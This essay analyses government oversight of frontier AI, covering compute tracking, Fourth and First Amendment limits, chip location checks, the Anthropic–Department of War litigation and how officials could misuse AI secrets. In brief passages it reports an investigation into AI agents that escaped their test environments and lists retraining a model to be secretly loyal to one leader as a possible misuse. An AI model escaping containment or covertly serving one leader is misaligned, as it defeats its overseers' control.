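Ignorance often fails to keep governments calm, contrary to what the argument about races assumes. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. This removed one of the main arguments for panic, but it didn't end the race, and the United States kept building missiles. Officials who know little about Chinese AI can likewise imagine the worst.

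Governments will learn about powerful models anyway, from the companies that want to sell to them. In sales presentations, these companies will emphasise what a model can do and probably say less about its tendency to ignore instructions. Safety reports could correct that impression. Kolt and colleagues argue that a duty to report safety tests could also deter developers from sacrificing safety for speed, because outsiders could check their claims. This is plausible for companies under the same regulator, but much less so between rival countries, because neither sees the other's reports.

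The best way to meet the objection about dangerous knowledge is to limit what a report contains. An official can decide whether hospitals need a warning without knowing how the developer trained the model. Incident reports are safer to share than capability reports because they mostly explain how a system failed rather than how to build one. However, a description of a broken safeguard should wait until the developer has repaired it.

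Even with these limits, learning that a model is exceptionally good at hacking could tempt a government, however little the report contains about how the model works. For misuse and accidents, the benefit of knowing seems clearly larger than this risk, because officials can protect people without having the model themselves. The benefit and risk are most closely balanced for power grabs, where the same information could help an honest government stop a plot or a dishonest one start it.

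## Privacy and civil-liberties objections to compute tracking

A government that searches for a secret training run has to collect records about many people who aren't running one. How much it learns about them depends on whether it tracks the chip, the customer who rents the chip, or the work the customer does on it.

The location of a chip in a data centre with 50,000 others reveals little about anyone. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify a city but not a building. But some gaming cards are fast enough to fall under US export rules, and a check on one of those could show which city a student lives in.

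Customer records are more personal. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to record each foreign customer's name, payment details, and the time and IP address of every log-in. These records might show that a large company is about to train a new model, but they would also identify a foreign journalist who rents a $10 server to store documents from a source, and show roughly where each log-in came from.

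The work itself is the most sensitive of the three. It includes a company's code and model weights, which are trade secrets, and it could include the name of the journalist's source.

### Comments on the 2024 cloud rule

The proposal covered only foreign customers, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers and web hosts, told the department that a provider can't know who is foreign without checking everybody. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, said Americans might have to show a passport or possibly a birth certificate, because foreigners can get driving licences too. It added that many providers would keep copies to prove they had checked, which would give hackers a new reason to attack those providers.

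The Coalition also thought the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover blogging platforms. If it did, people would have to identify themselves before publishing anything. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called the rule a threat to online free speech.

The Center for Democracy & Technology also objected to the duty to report foreign customers who might be training models useful for hacking. The rule's definition of malicious hacking included spreading disinformation, so almost any large model would qualify.

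The Coalition's best evidence came from a committee of industry executives that advises the president on telecommunications security. In 2023 the committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' use of American servers and could cause friction with allies. But a hacker can rent a cheap server with a stolen card and a false name. Someone who wants 29,000 chips for 100 days needs about $140 million and has to negotiate with the provider, which makes a false identity much harder to maintain. The committee's finding is therefore a weak reason to exempt the largest customers from identity checks, even though it is a good reason not to check everyone.

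The two sides also disagreed about cost. The department estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while the Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review. The survey came from a company that sells software for such reviews, and vetting someone who opens a small server account is much simpler than vetting a bank's corporate client. For a customer with several layers of shell companies, though, the banks' figure is probably closer than the department's.

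Some critics proposed alternatives. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), preferred exempting providers that run a good programme for detecting abuse. The software industry association SIIA (2024) and other trade groups suggested handling the AI reports in a separate rule.

Cloud companies disagree about compulsory screening. In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was due to renew his call for the government to require it, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Microsoft can afford compliance staff more easily than the Coalition's members, most of which are small or medium-sized.

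### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct one. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they give to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a man suspected of running an illegal distillery had no constitutional right to keep investigators from seeing his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given them to his banks. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) stated that the rule covers anything a person "voluntarily turns over to third parties", as quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026).

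The U.S. Supreme Court has since limited the third-party doctrine twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a phone's location records from the phone company (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), police investigating a robbery had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. The Court held 6–3 that this was also a search, although it covered only a few hours. The privacy scholar Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, writes that the decision dramatically curtails the doctrine. The decision did not settle whether warrants covering everyone in an area are valid.

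Nobody has tested these cases on compute records, but they suggest which records courts might protect. A company's name and total chip-hours resemble Miller's bank records and don't reveal anyone's movements. A log of one person's IP addresses over two years is closer to *Carpenter*, because it can show when that person was at home, at work or abroad. The files on a rented server are probably the best protected. MediaPost's *People Have 'Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy' In Location Data, SCOTUS Says* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan compared location data to emails and documents on Google's servers that "a user reasonably views as his own".

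Cloud providers have rights too. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. A provider could make the same argument if officials demanded its customer list on the spot.

The Fourth Amendment would least benefit the people whom the 2024 rule mainly targeted, because it generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States. A Kenyan student who rents a server while in Boston has rights against the US government that the same student would lack in Nairobi.

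The Stored Communications Act of 1986 created a more immediate problem for the rule. It requires officials to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before they can make most cloud providers hand over customer records. *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024), written by a former Google security director and a former top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, concluded that the compulsory reports would conflict with the act. The act's emergency exception applies only when someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. This objection seems decisive against a rule that an agency writes alone, but Congress could remove it by adding a narrow exception for very large compute rentals.

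Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, point out that the act still lets the government obtain some stored user content without a warrant. They propose requiring a warrant in every case.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects people from having to speak as well as from censorship. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that a duty to describe its model's catastrophic risks also forces it to give opinions on a controversial subject. The argument is much weaker against a requirement to report how many chips a customer rented, because that is a fact about a transaction.

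Bulk collection can also violate the First Amendment by discouraging people from associating. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. The state collected these names from tens of thousands of charities and almost never used them to start an investigation. Most cloud customers couldn't rely on this case, because renting a server isn't joining a group. A dissident organisation or a newspaper might, and the Court's reasoning counts against collecting everyone's details in case they turn out to be useful.

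Controls on code also raise free-speech objections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Other courts have let governments regulate what a program does, as opposed to what it expresses. A duty to identify large compute customers should survive this objection because it leaves them free to write and publish any code they like. A requirement to obtain a licence before publishing model weights would be more vulnerable. The US government has moved away from that approach for now. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 export rule formally removed a 2025 control on model weights while adding new controls on chips.

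### European law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects information about people but not about companies. A register showing that a company owns 20,000 chips would mostly fall outside the law, but it would cover the names of the company's owners and engineers and any record of an individual customer. A provider must have a legal basis for collecting such data, take no more than it needs, and delete what it no longer needs. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the 2024 American rule conflicted with the duty to delete, because providers would have had to keep every foreign customer's details for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

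The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any law limiting privacy to be necessary and proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone companies keep records of everyone's calls for at least six months. In 2022 it also rejected a rule that let the general public look up who ultimately owns a company. A European register of large compute customers could probably meet these standards if it covered few people and only regulators could read it, but a duty to identify everyone who rents a server probably could not.

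American surveillance can reach data stored in Europe. Bradshaw (2026), in *Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives*, explains that an order to disclose data binds a company wherever it stores that data, so a US order may cover the data of a French researcher who rents a server in Frankfurt from an American provider. Since September 2025, EU law has required cloud providers to publish some information about which governments can make such demands.

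### The dispute over chip backdoors

Chip buyers also worry that a device for locating a chip could let someone spy on it or switch it off. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company answered in a blog post in English and Chinese. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its chips have kill switches (controls that disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways into it), and opposes adding any.

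Nvidia objected on grounds of security as well as trust. Its chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and anyone who stole the key to a kill switch could turn those off. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) describes the company's main historical example, the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held a copy of every chip's key, but a researcher soon found a way to defeat the government's access, and officials gave up the plan. Nvidia contrasted this with software for finding a lost phone, which the owner can turn off and the maker can repair.

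This argument is strong against kill switches but much weaker against location checks. A chip can sign a random number and send it back without having a remote shutdown function. An attacker who broke the check could learn or fake the chip's location, which would be bad for export control but wouldn't shut down a hospital's scanner.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips in data centres. It uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia has not said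 when the requirement begins.

Customers know they are running Nvidia's software, so it isn't a backdoor. But in 2025 Nvidia defended such tools by arguing partly that users could turn them off, and a neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips will no longer have that choice. A future US government could ask Nvidia to collect more data through the same software, so customers will want the company to publish exactly what the software sends.

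### What bank reporting shows

Supporters of customer verification often compare it with banking. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks criminal. The US Treasury's financial crimes office received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than 72 percent of the staff it surveyed at six law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But most individual reports seem to lead nowhere. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, published data from 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts in a year and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the institutions that kept track, a median of 4 percent of those reports led to a follow-up inquiry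 from law enforcement. That figure understates the reports' usefulness because it misses cases where an agent searched the database without contacting the bank. The survey may overstate their usefulness, because it counts investigators who used reports in cases that didn't need them.

Banks also have a reason to report too much. A bank that misses a criminal may pay a large fine, while one that reports an innocent customer usually pays nothing. Cloud providers under a similar rule would probably behave the same way.

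The number of false alarms depends mostly on how many innocent people a system screens. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 10 are malicious. Its screening catches all 10 but also flags 1 percent of the innocent ones:

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about one in 101 flagged customers would be malicious. Investigators would have to question 1,000 innocent people or, more likely, ignore most of the reports.

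Now suppose the duty covers only the 200 largest customers, and five of the malicious ones are among them. One percent of the other 195 is about two customers, so five of the seven reports would be right. The provider would miss the five smaller offenders. That would matter a lot to a government hunting hackers but little to one looking for frontier developers, because small customers can't train a frontier model.

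Existing screening systems also produce many false alarms. European governments automatically compare air passengers' booking data with police databases and lists of risk criteria. In a 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice noted that human reviewers had found at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be false alarms.

### How reporting duties grow

Civil-liberties groups fear that a narrow duty will expand, and banking is a well-documented example. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, mainly to catch tax evaders and organised criminals who used cash and secret foreign accounts. In 1992 it authorised compulsory reports of suspicious transactions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it added intelligence work against terrorism to the act's purposes and extended the duties of many other businesses.

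The act's reach also grew without an amendment. Banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money. Inflation has since brought the transactions of many more ordinary people under the rule.

A compute threshold could also cover more customers as chips improve. The threshold in the November 2026 export rule equals roughly 760 H100s. If chips doubled in speed every two years, 95 new chips would reach it after six years. Raising the threshold would protect small customers, but more efficient algorithms would let those customers train more capable models. A regulator can't fully satisfy both concerns, so it should have to justify each change publicly instead of letting the threshold's coverage change by default.

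The plan to have cloud providers identify their customers has already expanded once, at least on paper. President Trump's order of January 2021 was about foreign hackers who rent American servers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the 2024 proposal combined that order with part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Before any customer data had been collected, the purpose would have expanded from countering hackers to monitoring AI development.

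A law could slow the gradual expansion of compute tracking by naming the permitted uses, forbidding others such as immigration enforcement, and expiring unless legislators renew it. These limits would help less against leaders who set out to use companies' secrets for political ends.

### Designs that reveal less

Most of the objections have a technical or legal answer, but governments and companies have adopted only some of them.

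| Objection | Design | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers come under suspicion | A high compute threshold | In use in the November export rule |
| The government builds a file on every customer | Providers keep the records until officials have a reason to ask | Partly in use: the export rule leaves much of the information with data centres |
| Officials read private work | A warrant for content | Partly in use: US law still has exceptions |
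| Location checks follow people | A coarse location, for data-centre chips only | Partly in use through Nvidia's software; the Chip Security Act is only a bill |
| Records last longer than their purpose | A fixed deletion date | EU law limits how long companies keep personal data; only proposed for US cloud checks |
| Inspectors see trade secrets | A proof that gives only a yes or no | Only proposed for checking training runs |

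Prompt deletion of identity documents is probably the easiest improvement. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted providers to destroy their copies soon after confirming that a customer was American. Compromise is harder for the records that providers keep, because officials need figures from every provider to calculate a customer's total. Providers could report only the company name and chip-hours of customers above the threshold, leaving out log-in records. They could also use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for adding up figures without anyone revealing their own. Employers in Boston have used it to calculate the gender pay gap without disclosing anyone's salary, but no government uses it to track compute.

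A yes-or-no proof would go further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a scheme that could work like this:

1. Each chip makes a record of the work it does, which the report calls a receipt.
2. A secure device beside the chips checks the receipts against a rule, such as a limit of 10^26 operations on any training run.
3. The device sends the inspector a signed statement that the developer did or did not obey the rule.
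4. The inspector checks the signature without seeing the code, the data or the weights.

If the device couldn't do the check automatically, an inspector could read the receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they remembered. The proposal doesn't solve some problems, including how to stop a developer from hiding extra computation in what it calls training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing partial reruns of a training run, like those Shavit proposed, inside similar secure hardware so that inspectors couldn't copy the developer's secrets.

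Some tools for verifying AI computations already exist. Microsoft sells a service that runs a model in a protected area of a processor and gives customers a verifiable statement of which model is running, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Purely mathematical proofs, which don't require trusting a chipmaker, are much slower. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods can need hundreds of seconds to prove one answer from a model with billions of weights. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a sample of the calculation, so it gives a weaker guarantee.

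Both tools show which model produced an answer, a much smaller task than proving how a developer trained a model over several months.

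## How governments can misuse what they learn

Developers' secrets are far more useful to a government than cloud customers' records, because a government could use them to fight a war, favour a company or win an election. The table lists what officials might obtain if the channels of visibility worked well.

| What officials hold | Why they might need it | How they could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
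| Test results for an unreleased model | To warn hospitals and banks | Demand the model for the armed forces before the public knows it exists |
| Software flaws that a model has found | To get them repaired | Keep them secret and use them to break into computers |
| Weaknesses in a developer's own security | To help close them | Steal the model, or threaten to expose the company |
| Model weights | To test a version without safeguards | Run a copy free of the developer's limits, or retrain it to be secretly loyal to one leader |
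| Release dates | To prepare defences in time | Delay a critic's launch until a friendly rival catches up, or trade shares |
| Commercial plans | To predict how widely a model will spread | Tip off a favoured competitor |

Some of these misuses have close precedents. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows, built a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and spied with it for years without telling Microsoft. Someone stole the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts even though Microsoft had released a patch in March. The NSA now leads the government's hacking tests of new AI models. If a model found thousands of flaws, the agency would have to decide whether to disclose each one or keep it secret for spying.

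Tax records provide a precedent for political misuse. In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax service, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. With the Treasury secretary's support, Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing. The government had collected the tax records lawfully and for a good reason, but the safety of the people on the list depended on one official's refusal. Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns four years later.

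### Access as leverage

A government can put pressure on a developer just by influencing when it releases a model. Suppose a new model will stay ahead of its rivals for four months. A 30-day delay uses up a quarter of that lead, which could easily cost a leading company more than the $1 million fines in state law. A company that wants to release another model six months later also has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials.

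In June 2026 the US government began to use this power. Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. The public also lost access, for nineteen days according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

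Conner argued in Lawfare in October that the voluntary scheme had become de facto licensing, a case Conner had made more fully in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounted to a licence, but after the controls on Anthropic, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. The Center for American Progress leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But OpenAI's Sam Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news", which suggests that the company would have preferred to refuse.

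"Licensing" is too generous a word in one respect, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date, get written reasons and appeal. De Mooy points out that nobody outside the scheme knows when the 30-day period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the time runs out. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

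The administration has a case for a voluntary scheme. Its order promised one within 60 days, while Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models by December. Mandatory review could also slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that even the June restrictions risked this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the government's benchmark is a sounder basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, because the benchmark can measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

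There is also a case for secrecy. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign hackers would learn which attacks the agency fears most. Companies also want the government to keep their secrets.

These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't explain why the government hides the rules. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so they know roughly what to expect, but their smaller competitors may not. De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades listed the encryption key lengths that trigger a review, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A similar split would work for AI.

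The choice of which "trusted partners" get early access to models gives officials another kind of leverage. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations have such access. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that early access could create a tier of companies with preferential access to the most capable models. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic one. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without a public list of partners, the excluded party might never find out.

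### Anthropic and the Department of War

The administration's harshest dispute with a developer, over how the armed forces could use a model, began months before the June order. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

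In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its limits and let the armed forces use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance laws were written without AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

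Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

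Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic a hostile party in a memo, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

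Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found no legal basis for the ban on contractors' unrelated business. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence.

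On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that the department couldn't be sure Claude would perform when needed. They saw the exclusion as a response to a refused contract term, not to Anthropic's opinions.

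The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant only deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but it reasonably worries that, on the majority's reading, a supplier that openly insists on contractual limits could count as a supply chain risk.

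The appeals court gave a good reason for the department not to *buy* Claude. An army shouldn't depend on a tool that may refuse an order in battle. That is a weaker reason for a special label, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The government's supporters have a point about who should make military decisions. MeriTalk quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The president, unlike Amodei, can be voted out. Yet the department could have changed suppliers without punishing Anthropic, and Lin's ruling left it free to do so. By June it had completed about two thirds of the switch, according to MeriTalk.

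Anthropic remains excluded from the department's supply chain. On 13 October, it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

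There is no public evidence that officials used confidential safety information against Anthropic. Lin wrote that Michael's four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale. As she describes it, the memo relied on the contract talks, Anthropic's statements to the press and general weaknesses of AI models. As a customer, the department did know some things about Claude, including that a commercial version had refused some requests from the government's disease control agency. But buyers ordinarily learn such things, and this knowledge didn't come from a required disclosure or a safety test.

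Test results might even have protected Anthropic. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, but the government's file contained no explanation of why this testing would miss hidden sabotage. If an independent body had also held the results, officials would have found it harder to claim a danger the tests didn't support.

It is harder to tell whether the June export controls drew on private information. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access to it, so officials may have learned something in private that led to the controls. But Anthropic had also publicly announced the model's hacking ability in April, so the government could have acted on public information alone.

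### Legal routes to control

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand information from developers, also lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before others. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces up to a year in prison. The government could plausibly use the act to order more of a model that a company already sells. Making Anthropic train a version without its usual refusals would be harder, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits on surveillance and weapons are such terms. Hegseth designated the company instead, so no court had to decide whether the act could force it to comply.

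Procurement exclusions require less from the company, but the law limits them more tightly. Under both laws in the Anthropic case, the head of the department must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An exclusion can't legally stop the public from buying a model, but it can frighten customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

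Export controls may be the most powerful of these tools, because foreigners can use a model on the internet as soon as Americans can. They are also the hardest to challenge, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law that normally lets courts strike down arbitrary actions by federal agencies. A company can still claim that a control violates the Constitution, but it would have to prove something like retaliation, not just poor reasoning.

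No ordinary law clearly lets a president take over an AI company. The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority, and the owners got their mills back. An AI developer could also get its building back after such a ruling, but by then officials could have copied its model's weights, and the developer would have no way to confirm that they had deleted every copy.

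### Nationalisation and public stakes

Some people think the government should take charge openly. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would bring the leading developers into a single government-led project by about 2028, and he mostly welcomed this. He argued that start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that it is safer to put superhuman AI under a chain of command with constitutional checks than to leave it to a company's chief executive.

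*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, tentatively argued against having a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several companies can compete, compare their models with one another's and refuse a government's requests, and a single project would remove those checks. It might also be no more secure, since foreign spies would try harder to break into it.

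The Anthropic dispute adds to the case against a single project. When the company refused to allow mass surveillance, the department had to look for another supplier and explain itself in court. In a nationalised project, an objector would be an employee, whom the government could replace quietly. Aschenbrenner's argument about constitutional checks depends on courts and legislators knowing what is going on, and they would know very little about a secret military project.

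A public stake is a milder option. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take almost 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, supported giving taxpayers a share in profits they had helped to fund, while Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called the deal a step towards socialism. A similar stake in an AI developer would spread some of AI's gains, but it would also give the government a financial reason to approve that developer's models and delay its rivals'.

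How much power a government gains from a stake in a company depends on the stake's terms. When a Japanese company bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could extend that veto to decisions about who may use a model. If the aim is to share profits, a fund outside the president's control could hold non-voting shares and receive no confidential information.

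### A central store of secrets

Officials can also do harm without meaning to. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigations covering 21.5 million people. The files included applicants' debts, foreign contacts and mental health treatment. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials suspected China. The intruders had been in the agency's network for about a year before anyone noticed. In November 2014 the agency's inspector general had warned that several systems lacked valid security approval, and had advised the agency to consider shutting them down.

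A store of AI secrets would hold fewer files, but each could be worth more to a spy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 5 percent chance of losing their secrets to hackers in a given year, for an average of 0.25 losses a year. If a government office held copies from all five and had the same 5 percent chance of losing them all in a single breach, it would add 0.05 × 5, or another 0.25. The office would double the expected losses even though its security was as good as the companies'.

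Governments can reduce the risk of theft by collecting less. Testers can usually work with a model on the developer's computers, or through a secure connection, without keeping its weights. An office that needs to know how a company protects its weights could inspect the defences and record only whether the company had fixed the problems inspectors found. Some secrets would still have to leave the company, but a thief would find much less in one place.

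### Safeguards and how they could fail

A purpose limit lets officials use information only for the reason they collected it. For example, a law could forbid the government to use safety reports when it awards contracts. But officials can't forget what they have read when they move to another task. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is now building the system developers are supposed to use to warn the government about incidents. Another of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The investigation may well be justified, but a company under investigation that reports an escape to the task force also reports it to the head of the agency investigating it.

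Giving the testing and the buying to different organisations would help. The NSA, which decides which models the framework covers, belongs to the Department of War. CAISI, the civilian testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposes export controls. Neither is independent of officials who can punish a developer. Congress could create a separate testing agency with its own budget and forbid it to share more than a warning. But the president appoints the heads of most agencies and might order them to share more.

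Sending a warning to several recipients makes it harder for one leader to suppress it or use it alone. This protection can disappear if they all depend on one agency's summary. State governments are useful recipients because the president can't dismiss their officials. The state limits on sharing companies' internal risk assessments are inconvenient in an emergency, but they also make it harder for a federal official to collect the assessments for leverage.

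Briefing legislators can achieve little if they aren't allowed to discuss what they hear. In 2003 the administration of George W. Bush briefed a few members of Congress on its secret wiretapping programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe, and the public learned about the wiretapping from a newspaper two years later. Notices about AI would have to go to legislators of both parties, who would need technical staff with security clearances.

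Inspectors general can demand an agency's internal documents, but a president can easily fire them, as the mass dismissals of January 2025 showed. Even inspectors who keep their jobs can only recommend changes, as the breach at the Office of Personnel Management showed.

Access logs, which record who opened which file, deter casual snooping. But they did not stop Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax service, from stealing the tax returns of President Trump and thousands of wealthy people and giving them to journalists. Prosecutors said he had used broad searches to hide what he was looking for. He went to prison in 2024, after newspapers had published much of the information. Logs also don't record what an official tells a minister in conversation.

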